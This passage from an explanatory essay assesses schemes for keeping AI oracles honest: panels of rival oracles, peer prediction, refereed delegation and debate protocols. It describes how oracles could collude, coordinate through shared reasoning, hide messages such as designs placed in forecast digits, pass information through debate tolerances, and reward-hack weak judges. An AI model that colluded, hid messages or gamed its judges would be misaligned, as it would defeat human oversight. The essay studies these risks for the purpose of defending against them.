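| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows about all these circumstances | Systems lack strategically relevant knowledge | Train each system on its task and leave out the general circumstances |

Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to choose most of the arrangements in the last column. Competing proposals and diverse critics improve the quality of answers even if no oracle is lying. In the protein case, some oracles would propose molecules, others would look for toxicity or infertility, and none would remember earlier questions. He thinks such a system could be trustworthy even if none of its parts were.

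Soares has objected that splitting an AI into separate services either loses the heart of its intelligence or leaves one service intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, he also distinguishes his proposal from amplification schemes that combine many instances of one AI. He says those schemes lack diverse or competing systems, adversarial roles, and any concern with collusion. By this standard, five copies of one oracle wouldn't count as a panel.

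The argument assumes that people can restrict the information AI systems receive during development and use. This is reasonable for what an oracle receives along with a question, but much less realistic for what it learned in training if the training data included most of the internet. Such an oracle would probably have read about proposals to set oracles against each other. It seems safer to assume, as Bostrom does, that oracles could infer each other's existence, so developers can't rely much on the last row of the table.

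### Yudkowsky and Soares's objection

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect any AIs smart enough to matter to collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare having AIs oversee each other to a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. At first the sociopaths fight among themselves, and the children benefit. The children may also have a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. But once the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves, the rewards no longer protect the children.

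Their second argument is that adding AIs mostly makes the set-up so complex that people can't see where it will fail. For instance, an AI that monitors another has to understand every trick the other might use, but must not be so capable that it could betray people itself. They conclude that people who can't get one AI to do good work are unlikely to succeed by adding more.

The sociopaths in the city comparison remember each other, talk freely, and have years to plot, all advantages that Drexler's design is meant to deny the AIs. The conclusion about adding AIs is also too strong as a general rule. An unproven checker can remove most of the harm from an oracle's mistakes if its failures are independent of the oracle's. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that collusion would destroy this independence, so the value of adding a checker depends on how likely collusion is.

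They argue more convincingly that misaligned AIs would have most reason to search for ways to collude if people asked them to help build an aligned superintelligence, because success would permanently end those AIs' chances of taking control. An oracle with such ambitions might gain nothing from lying about a cancer drug. A panel could therefore have an excellent record in medicine and still fail when people asked it about AI safety, which is one of the main uses Drexler has in mind.

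### Whether oracles would have lasting goals

An oracle has a reason to collude only if it cares about something other than answering the current question well. Yudkowsky has long argued against imagining an oracle without goals. In a passage from *Dreams of Friendliness* quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, he considers a person who is asked the time and answers "7:30". The person wanted to answer, even though they don't feel that any goal was involved, and they could answer only because they had earlier bought a watch and, as a child, learned to turn their head.

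This argument shows that an oracle has to pursue some goal while it works, but that goal could end once it has answered the question. Bostrom describes an oracle whose only goal is to answer one question, which people load into its memory before they start it. It shuts down as soon as it has answered, and people reset it before asking another question. Drexler's use of fixed models that treat each question as new has a similar purpose.

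Resetting the oracles removes one important reason to collude. Suppose two oracles each gain 1 every time they get away with a joint lie, and people offer either oracle a reward of 5 for exposing the other, which would end the joint lies. If there is only one question, an oracle gains more by exposing the lie. But if the oracles expect more than five questions, each gains more in total by colluding. Neither has to trust the other's good nature, because each can see that the other would lose future gains by exposing the lie. Oracles that don't remember earlier questions and have no stake in later ones have no such gains to protect.

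However, resetting an oracle doesn't remove goals that training has built into it. If a network has acquired a preference about the long-term future, every run of it will have that preference, including runs that remember nothing. Such an oracle would have a stake in later questions even if a different run answered them. Drexler's argument allows for this, since he treats the components as actors that could in principle collude. Yudkowsky and Soares consider lasting goals very likely in systems powerful enough to matter. If they are right, Drexler has to rely on the other conditions, especially diversity and sensitivity to defectors.

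### Coordinating without messages

Oracles that cannot communicate might still coordinate because they reason alike. In the extreme case, two identical copies of a deterministic program always give the same answer to the same input, so neither could expose the other's lies.

In this example, two oracles each decide whether to tell a particular lie. If only one lies, it loses 5 and the other receives 5 for exposing it. The table shows one oracle's payoffs.

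| | The other lies | The other is honest |
|---|---|---|
| It lies | 1 | −5 |
| It is honest | 5 | 0 |

An oracle does better by being honest, whatever the other oracle does. If it treats the other's choice as fixed, it will therefore be honest. But it might reason that the other is working through the same problem in the same way and will reach the same decision. It would then compare only the outcomes in which their choices match, and would prefer to lie, because it gets 1 if both lie and 0 if both are honest. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrational, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is sound.

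Let *c* be the probability that the other oracle makes the same choice. An oracle that reasons in this second way expects *c* − 5(1 − *c*) from lying and 5(1 − *c*) from honesty, so it lies when

*c* > 10(1 − *c*).

This requires *c* to be above about 91%. Raising the reward for exposing a lie from 5 to 95 raises the threshold to 99%. But if the reward stays at 5 and a successful joint lie is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 1%.

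This example offers some support to both sides of the dispute. Building the oracles differently lowers *c*, and rewarding critics well raises the threshold, as Drexler would hope. But Yudkowsky and Soares's point about stakes also applies, because people can't offer an ambitious AI anything comparable to control of the future. And if two oracles are identical, no reward is large enough, since neither ever expects to collect it.

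Participants in one online discussion worked out how this could defeat the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Two of these oracles could each hide in their answers the design of an AI that would reward any oracle that had done the same. If people read one oracle's answer and built the AI, it would reward the other oracle, whose answer had been erased. The oracles could hide the design in the least significant digits of a forecast, where it would hardly affect accuracy.

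One participant pointed out that the scheme works only if people build the AI in time, and thought this was unlikely at first. Rounding the forecasts would also close that channel. But building only one oracle isn't enough, because an oracle that merely suspects others exist might still try the trade.

Isolation can fail in simpler ways too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that current AIs can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. Any system that passes one oracle's answer to another is a possible channel, so the doctors would want short answers in a fixed format. A critic of schemes in which AIs watch each other has suggested the more drastic approach of building one AI that thinks only about the engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about any minds, human or artificial. This would avoid giving oracles a reason to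 study each other, but people would lose the benefit of comparing their answers.

### Whether one honest oracle is enough

Adding more oracles helps only if the rest of the system responds to a lone dissenter. Suppose nine critics review the protein, and each has a 30% chance of being both honest and able to spot the danger, independently of the others. There is a 96% chance that at least one will raise the alarm. If the doctors go by majority vote, at least five must raise it, and the chance of that is only 10%. This is why Drexler emphasizes designs in which collusion fails unless every oracle takes part. The dissenter doesn't have to be honest by nature, as long as exposing the others serves its goals.

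Acting on a single alarm has two problems. First, critics make mistakes. If each of the nine has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good protein, at least one will object to 61% of good proteins. Second, a dishonest critic could block any treatment by raising a false alarm.

The doctors therefore need a way to tell good objections from bad ones. If a critic says that the protein will make patients infertile, and names the tissue it damages, the doctors can test the claim in animals. But if the critic says only that its analysis indicates danger, they still have to decide which AI to believe. So one honest oracle is enough if it can point to something people can check, or if people can do without every plan that draws an objection. Having oracles argue in front of a judge is one way to turn vague objections into checkable ones.

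In a forum exchange with Drexler, a critic conceded that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include one that turned on the others, but doubted that this would necessarily accomplish anything constructive for humanity. An oracle could expose a rival's dangerous protein and then recommend an equally dangerous one of its own, so exposing a lie can protect people from that lie and still leave them without a good answer.

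A researcher who finds Drexler's arguments convincing thinks preventing collusion would take careful design and a large group of AIs. The researcher expects the probability of collusion in an unconstrained game between just two AIs to approach 1 as their capabilities grow. This seems a reasonable reading of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, since two similar oracles would meet almost all of them if they interacted freely and repeatedly.

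### Paying oracles to match each other

People could give oracles a reason not to coordinate on lies by rewarding them for accurate reports. Joint scoring rules do this by comparing forecasts with what happens. Other schemes compare the oracles' reports with each other, so nobody has to wait for an outcome.

The simplest of these pays everyone who gives the majority answer. Developers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have tried to use it to establish facts about the outside world. Like Bostrom, they hope that reporters who can't coordinate will settle on the truth.

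An attacker can make reporters in this scheme lie by promising a bribe that never has to be paid. Suppose each reporter receives 1 for agreeing with the majority. The attacker promises to pay 1.1 to anyone who reports a certain falsehood, but only if the majority reports the truth. If the majority does report the truth, a reporter who lied gets 1.1 instead of 1. If the majority reports the falsehood, a reporter who lied gets 1 instead of 0. Lying pays more either way, so everyone lies and the attacker pays nothing. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) identifies this weakness in SchellingCoin, a scheme of this type.

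*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) raises a more general objection. Human reporters can talk by email or on social media and make binding agreements through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically. A large enough coalition can then lie without penalty. Isolated oracles couldn't sign a contract, but they might be able to make similarly reliable commitments if they could inspect each other's code.

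### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a more sophisticated approach that economists developed for human reviewers. It pays a reviewer for how much its report helps to predict another reviewer's report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the question.
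2. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant B was to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads participant A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. A's payment is the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up the payments.

Nobody needs to know the right answer. The idea is that an informed, honest answer is useful for predicting other answers, including wrong ones. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will make mistakes.

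Suppose two reviewers, A and B, independently study each protein in a long list and classify it as safe or unsafe. Each finds half of the proteins safe, and their findings match 80% of the time. Before reading A's report on a protein, the expert assigns B's actual report a probability of 50%. If A's report matches B's, reading it raises this probability to 80%, and A receives ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the reports differ, the probability falls to 20%, and A receives ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92.

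| A reports | B reports | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| What it found | What it found | 0.19 |
| The opposite of what it found | What it found | −0.64 |
| Always "safe" | What it found | −0.22 |
| Always "safe" | Always "safe" | 0 |
| The opposite of what it found | The opposite of what it found | 0.19 |

If B is honest, A's best strategy is to be honest too. But the last two rows are also equilibria, because neither reviewer can gain by changing only its own reports. When both always say "safe", the expert learns to predict this with certainty, so no report from A can improve the prediction, and neither reviewer has a reason to study the protein. When both reverse their findings, their reports match as often as before, so they earn as much as honest reviewers.

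Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium of their procedure and that no other equilibrium pays participants more. This gives participants a reason to avoid the uninformative equilibrium, but not the reversed one, which can pay just as much as honesty. The result also depends on an expert that adjusts to how participants behave. If the expert in the example kept expecting honest reports, two reviewers that always said "safe" would each earn 0.47, more than twice the payment for honesty. Paying experts for accurate predictions can prevent this in principle, but the experiments used fixed experts.

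The proof also assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem allows these beliefs to differ, as long as they are drawn from the same population. With enough participants and experts, no participant can then gain more than a small amount by lying alone. The numbers required can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the theorem's two limits on variation both equal 1, which allows the models' probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. To ensure with 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying alone, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

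### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which greatly reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewarding the model based on direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

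Other experiments measured how well the scores distinguished models told to answer honestly from models told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A knowledgeable juror can work out most of a case alone, so an informant's testimony makes little difference. An ignorant juror relies on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony hurts a lot. The scores therefore separate honest from dishonest informants more clearly when the juror knows less.

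This is encouraging for doctors who know much less than their oracles, but the scores were poor predictors of whether an individual answer was correct. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19. With an expert of 7 billion, about the size of the largest participant, it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores. The direct verdicts of a judge that size had a correlation of 0.24. Averaging over whole subjects gave correlations of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

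The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers to find one that works. But a deceptive oracle might answer those questions honestly.

Most of the deceptive models had been prompted to deceive. The pattern was similar for one that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback. All the models are far weaker than current ones, and none was trying to coordinate with others to defeat the scoring.

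Qiu and colleagues present only initial results on collusion. They varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better when two models were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even in that case, a model would on average have lowered its own score by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same.

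Like the theorems, that last result concerns a model that changes its answers on its own. The researchers acknowledge that they have no guarantee against participants that change their answers together. If most of the doctors' oracles told the same lie about the protein, peer prediction could reward them for it and penalize the one that told the truth. The doctors would be better protected if they let the truthful oracle show them something they could test.

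## Letting oracles dispute before a weaker judge

Suppose one oracle tells the doctors that the protein will make patients infertile, and another says it won't. The doctors know too little biology to tell which is right. But if the oracles keep explaining where they differ, they may narrow their disagreement to a point the doctors can check themselves. Computer scientists have worked out when this succeeds, starting with disputes about calculations.

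### Finding the first disputed step

*Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation of computation, in which a client with a weak computer gives the same job to two or more servers that it doesn't trust. The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. A later article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives a method for any efficiently computable function, in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the job's length.

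Suppose the job takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and two servers report different results. The dispute then proceeds by halving:

1. The client supplied the program and the input, so both servers agree on the contents of the computer's memory at the start. They disagree about the contents at the end.
2. The client asks each server for a short fingerprint of the memory halfway through, after 2³⁹ steps.
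3. If the fingerprints differ, the servers parted ways in the first half of the job. If they match, the servers parted ways in the second half. The client keeps that half and discards the other.
4. The client repeats this until one step is left, which takes 40 rounds. The servers agree on the memory before that step and disagree about it afterwards.
5. The client carries out that step and sees which server got it wrong.

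The fingerprints come from a collision-resistant hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. A single step of a program uses only a few values from memory, and a server can prove that those values match a fingerprint without sending the rest of the memory. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers.

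A lying server can put its lie anywhere in the calculation, but that only changes where the halving ends. If nine servers give the same wrong result and one gives the right one, a majority vote picks the wrong result, but the honest server still wins its dispute with each of the nine.

However, if both servers make the same error, they report the same result. There is no dispute, so the client accepts the result without checking any steps. This also happens if both servers correctly run a program that contains the wrong definition of a cure.

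### What a judge can learn from one prover, or two

For some questions, a weak judge can catch a lying oracle without help from a rival oracle. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge with limited time can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the question, however long it takes.

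The main technique can be shown with a sum. Take a polynomial in 40 variables, in which no variable has a power above 3, and suppose an oracle claims to know its total over all 2⁴⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The judge can't add up a trillion terms, but can do the following:

1. The oracle states the total, along with a polynomial in the first variable alone, which it says is what remains after summing over the other 39.
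2. The judge puts 0 and 1 into this short polynomial and checks that the two values add up to the stated total.
3. The judge picks a random number from about a billion possibilities, puts it in place of the first variable, and asks the oracle to justify the resulting value in the same way.
4. After 40 rounds every variable has a random value, and the judge evaluates the original polynomial once.

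If the stated total is false, the short polynomial must also be false to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree on at most three numbers, so the chance that a random number makes the false claim true is at most three in a billion. Over 40 rounds, the chance that the oracle passes with a false total is less than one in eight million.

In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that a polynomial-time judge can check solutions to any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate. This class includes problems whose solutions are so long that reading one would take exponential time. The judge asks one prover about several randomly chosen parts of the solution and asks the other about one of those parts. Neither knows what the other was asked, so they can't adjust false answers to match.

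For oracles, this would mean cutting every channel between them while the judge questions them. They wouldn't need different designs or opposed goals. The theorem holds even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so it covers two copies of one dishonest model. Those copies could easily fool doctors who merely compared their answers, but they fail here because the judge asks unpredictable questions and no false story can satisfy all the mathematical checks.

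The other assumptions are harder to meet. An honest prover may need unlimited computing power, which no real oracle has. The question also needs an exact mathematical definition, which questions that depend on human judgment don't have. In the example, the judge ends by evaluating the polynomial at random numbers far from 0 and 1. A formula has a value there, but if 0 means a symptom is absent and 1 means it is present, a doctor's judgment is undefined when the symptom's value is 517. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the theorem about PSPACE is false if the calculation can consult a "black box", which gives answers but can't be inspected. The paper treats human judgment as a black box and shows that a judge can still verify answers that depend on it if the provers compete.

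### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decide who won. The winner gains whatever the loser loses. The proposal is mainly a training method. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, systems that practise against each other should learn to give true answers, including to questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

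*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program too long for anyone to review. The first debater wrote the program, and the second, the critic, claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step. The critic says that one step calls a library (shared code) that doesn't do what the first debater says. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the working system uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

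Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debates of moderate length let a judge with limited time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This is because a debate is a game in which the debater with the right answer can open with an argument that leaves them a sound response to any reply, and can keep doing so until the debate ends. Each extra round lets the judge decide problems that need a longer chain of arguments and replies.

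*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) accepts the theorem but warns against concluding from it that people could supervise any AI that solves PSPACE problems. The theorem proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show that training will find it, which may be as hard as solving the original problem.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with people, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

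Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes with about 300 digits each. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can prove that the number isn't prime, using a fast test that doesn't reveal the factors. But the debate requires him to pick a range where Alice is wrong, and he doesn't know which one that is. Whichever he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges. When they reach a single candidate, it will almost certainly not be a factor, and Alice will appear to be right.

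Alice doesn't know where her mistake is either, so cleverer questions can't get her to reveal it. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because an honest server has already run all 2⁴⁰ steps and can report what the memory contained after any of them. But an oracle's argument about biology may have far more parts than any oracle could examine.

The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate deals with this by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob points to a step he disputes, and the human judges only that step. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated that if the argument is a circuit of *s* simple logical operations,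 the judge needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For 2⁴⁰ operations, that is 43 bits, of which 40 identify the operation Bob disputes and three give its result and two inputs.

Human judgments are often uncertain, so another version of the protocol has Alice give a probability at each step. If Bob objects, the judge estimates the true probability from repeated samples. The number of samples depends on *K*, a measure of how strongly small errors in the judgments can affect the conclusion. It doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but the published formula still gives at least 19 million samples when *K* is 1. If the disputed step requires a human judgment, every sample is one. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

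The protocol also tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. When *K* is 1, the judge ignores any error below one part in 600. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater could use this tolerance to pass the judge information about something other than the question, without hurting its chance of winning. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So even when the verdict is correct, an oracle can still influence the doctors somewhat by choosing among acceptable arguments. The researchers propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which reduces the information a debater can pass this way but doesn't eliminate it.

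The main cost of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody has to write the full argument. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, avoids this by changing Bob's job:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, without having to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
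4. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. Alice earns rewards for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities, and Bob loses what she gains.

In the primes example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has roughly a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice can gain only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong, and she has no idea where the factor is, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

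Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob with not much more computing power than Alice can hold his own on average, however she cheats. The extra work grows quickly with the number of smaller claims, *q*, because it includes a factor of *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten.

An honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller claim that might come up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its six authors found and fixed the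 mistake, and the corrected text dates from July 2026.

### Catching lies by sampling

Those three authors also worked on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a question about scientific papers. Suppose the debaters accept that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so Alice has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks a paper at random from those she cited, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misrepresented one, because a sixth is a quarter of two thirds.

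If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie would be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

In general, Bob can find a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ* at each level of the argument, where *ρ* is the stability measure from before. With three levels and *ρ* = 4, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim could mean examining 99³ of them, or nearly a million.

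Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question. Prover-estimator debate guaranteed only that Bob would have a good reply to each of Alice's strategies and would do well on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can work in substantially fewer steps, so any further progress has to come from knowing something about how people judge.

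This limit matters for the protein, because "safe" means that no tissue suffers serious harm. If Alice divides her claim into 99 parts, one for each tissue, a single false part overturns the conclusion. The value of *ρ* is then 99, and random sampling is no better than checking the claims one by one. An argument that the protein shrinks tumours can rest on many studies that each add a little support, but an argument that it harms nothing is much more likely to depend on every part being right. These protocols therefore suit claims of benefit better than claims of safety.

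They also inherit any flaws in what the debaters agreed to count as evidence, such as misleading trials. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal results on debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. It instead models a human who may carry out a check wrongly, so its guarantees depend on how often the human makes such mistakes and how often the check itself passes a false claim.

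### Experiments with weaker judges

In most early experiments, debaters could see a long text, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate was usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue, and finding that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debating models were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade. Other experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results when judges could see all the material themselves, so part of the benefit had evidently come from having someone find the right passage.

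In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed disputed claims about Covid-19 and the climate. A consultant who argued for the truth improved their accuracy more than a debate did, but a confidently wrong one sharply reduced it. Debate was more robust, particularly for the weaker judge, so people who don't know whether their adviser is honest have good reason to prefer it.

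In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column shows the improvement over consultancy in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

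| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

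Having a more skilful debater didn't guarantee that debate would help. The two smaller Qwen models differ more in skill than the two larger ones, yet only the larger pair benefited. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs this explanation is tentative, but people can look for both conditions before relying on a debate. Debate helped mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

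The theory concerns systems trained to win, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. When the model trained only to satisfy the judge, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training with a critic as well raised accuracy to 74.7%, where it stayed. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between judge-only training at its peak and training with an answer key. The stability matters more than the extra two points because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so don't know when to stop training.

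Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Another group's critics learned to defeat a weak judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

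Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting those the judge preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no difference. That result and the finding about single critiques suggest that much of the benefit so far comes from an independent second look rather than from a contest between trained opponents. The programming, puzzle and mathematics tasks may be too easy for the contest to matter.

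The results with human judges are less reassuring. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant produced no improvement. Many participants had begun with a false belief about the topic, so the debates did correct mistakes, but final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above random guessing. A weighted vote among several people raised it to 65.3%. AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

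In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories and asked them to name the culprit. When one side used extra words, jargon, fallacies or a strong first impression, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so cruder attempts might have a smaller effect, though an oracle trained against human judges could have a larger one.

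None of these studies establishes how debate copes with obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks that experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect the problem, and wants new datasets designed to test for it. The gap also affects plans to rely on debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how developers might argue that debate training had made a system honest. Such an argument needs, among other things, a reason to think that debaters won't win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

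### Chess advisers who may be lying

Chess offers a way to study people who take advice from something much stronger than themselves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training friendly chess oracles to help the player win and deceptive ones to make the player lose. The player receives an oracle at random and knows the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind it is.

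Suppose the player wins half of their games alone, 90% by always following a friendly oracle, and 5% by always following a deceptive one. Always following the oracle then beats playing alone only if the chance that it is friendly is above about 53%. At lower odds, the player might still gain from advice, for example by following only moves they understand. If players did best to ignore an oracle with a 40% chance of being friendly, Miller and colleagues would take that as a bad sign for dealing with more general oracles.

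The deceptive oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, or the player will stop listening. It needs moves that look good but fail several turns later, so it has to understand how people see the board. The friendly oracle may struggle to earn the player's trust, because the best move may look strange and a deceptive oracle can copy anything it says to seem trustworthy. The paper therefore suggests giving the player both oracles, without revealing which is which, and letting them debate each move.

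In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong began playing games like this, in which strong human players acted as advisers and some of them lied. A few games can show what deceptive advice looks like, but they are too few to measure how often players would detect it.

Chess should be a favourable case for debate. If one adviser says a move loses the queen, the player can ask for the exact sequence and try it on the board. The rules settle which moves are legal, and the game is over within hours. But many disagreements between strong players are about which of two quiet positions is better in the long run. The advisers could propose lines of play for hours without reaching a position a beginner can evaluate.

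### When the last step is a fact about the world

Suppose the doctors try to settle the infertility dispute by halving. One oracle forecasts that a patient will be fertile five years after treatment, and the other that she won't. They agree about her condition today, so six rounds of halving would be enough to find the first of the 60 months about which they disagree. It might be month 31, when one oracle forecasts normal hormone levels and the other forecasts a fall. The doctors now have a precise question, but they can't run month 31 of the patient's life to see which oracle is right, as a client can run one step of a program.

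The oracles could divide that month into smaller events, such as the protein binding to a certain receptor. Sometimes this will produce a question that a laboratory can answer in a week. The debate will then have been very useful, because the doctors would never have known to test that receptor. In other cases the oracles will agree about every reaction that anyone can reproduce in a dish, but disagree about what thousands of those reactions do together over two years in a living body. The only decisive check may then be to treat people and wait, which is the risk the doctors wanted to avoid by using the oracle.

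Halving also requires both sides to describe what happens between the start and the end in the same terms. Two servers running the same program do this, so if their results differ, there is a first step where they diverge. But one oracle may describe the body through cells and another through statistical patterns in patient records, so there may be no shared sequence of events to divide. The doctors could make both oracles use the same simulator, but then they would have to trust the simulator.

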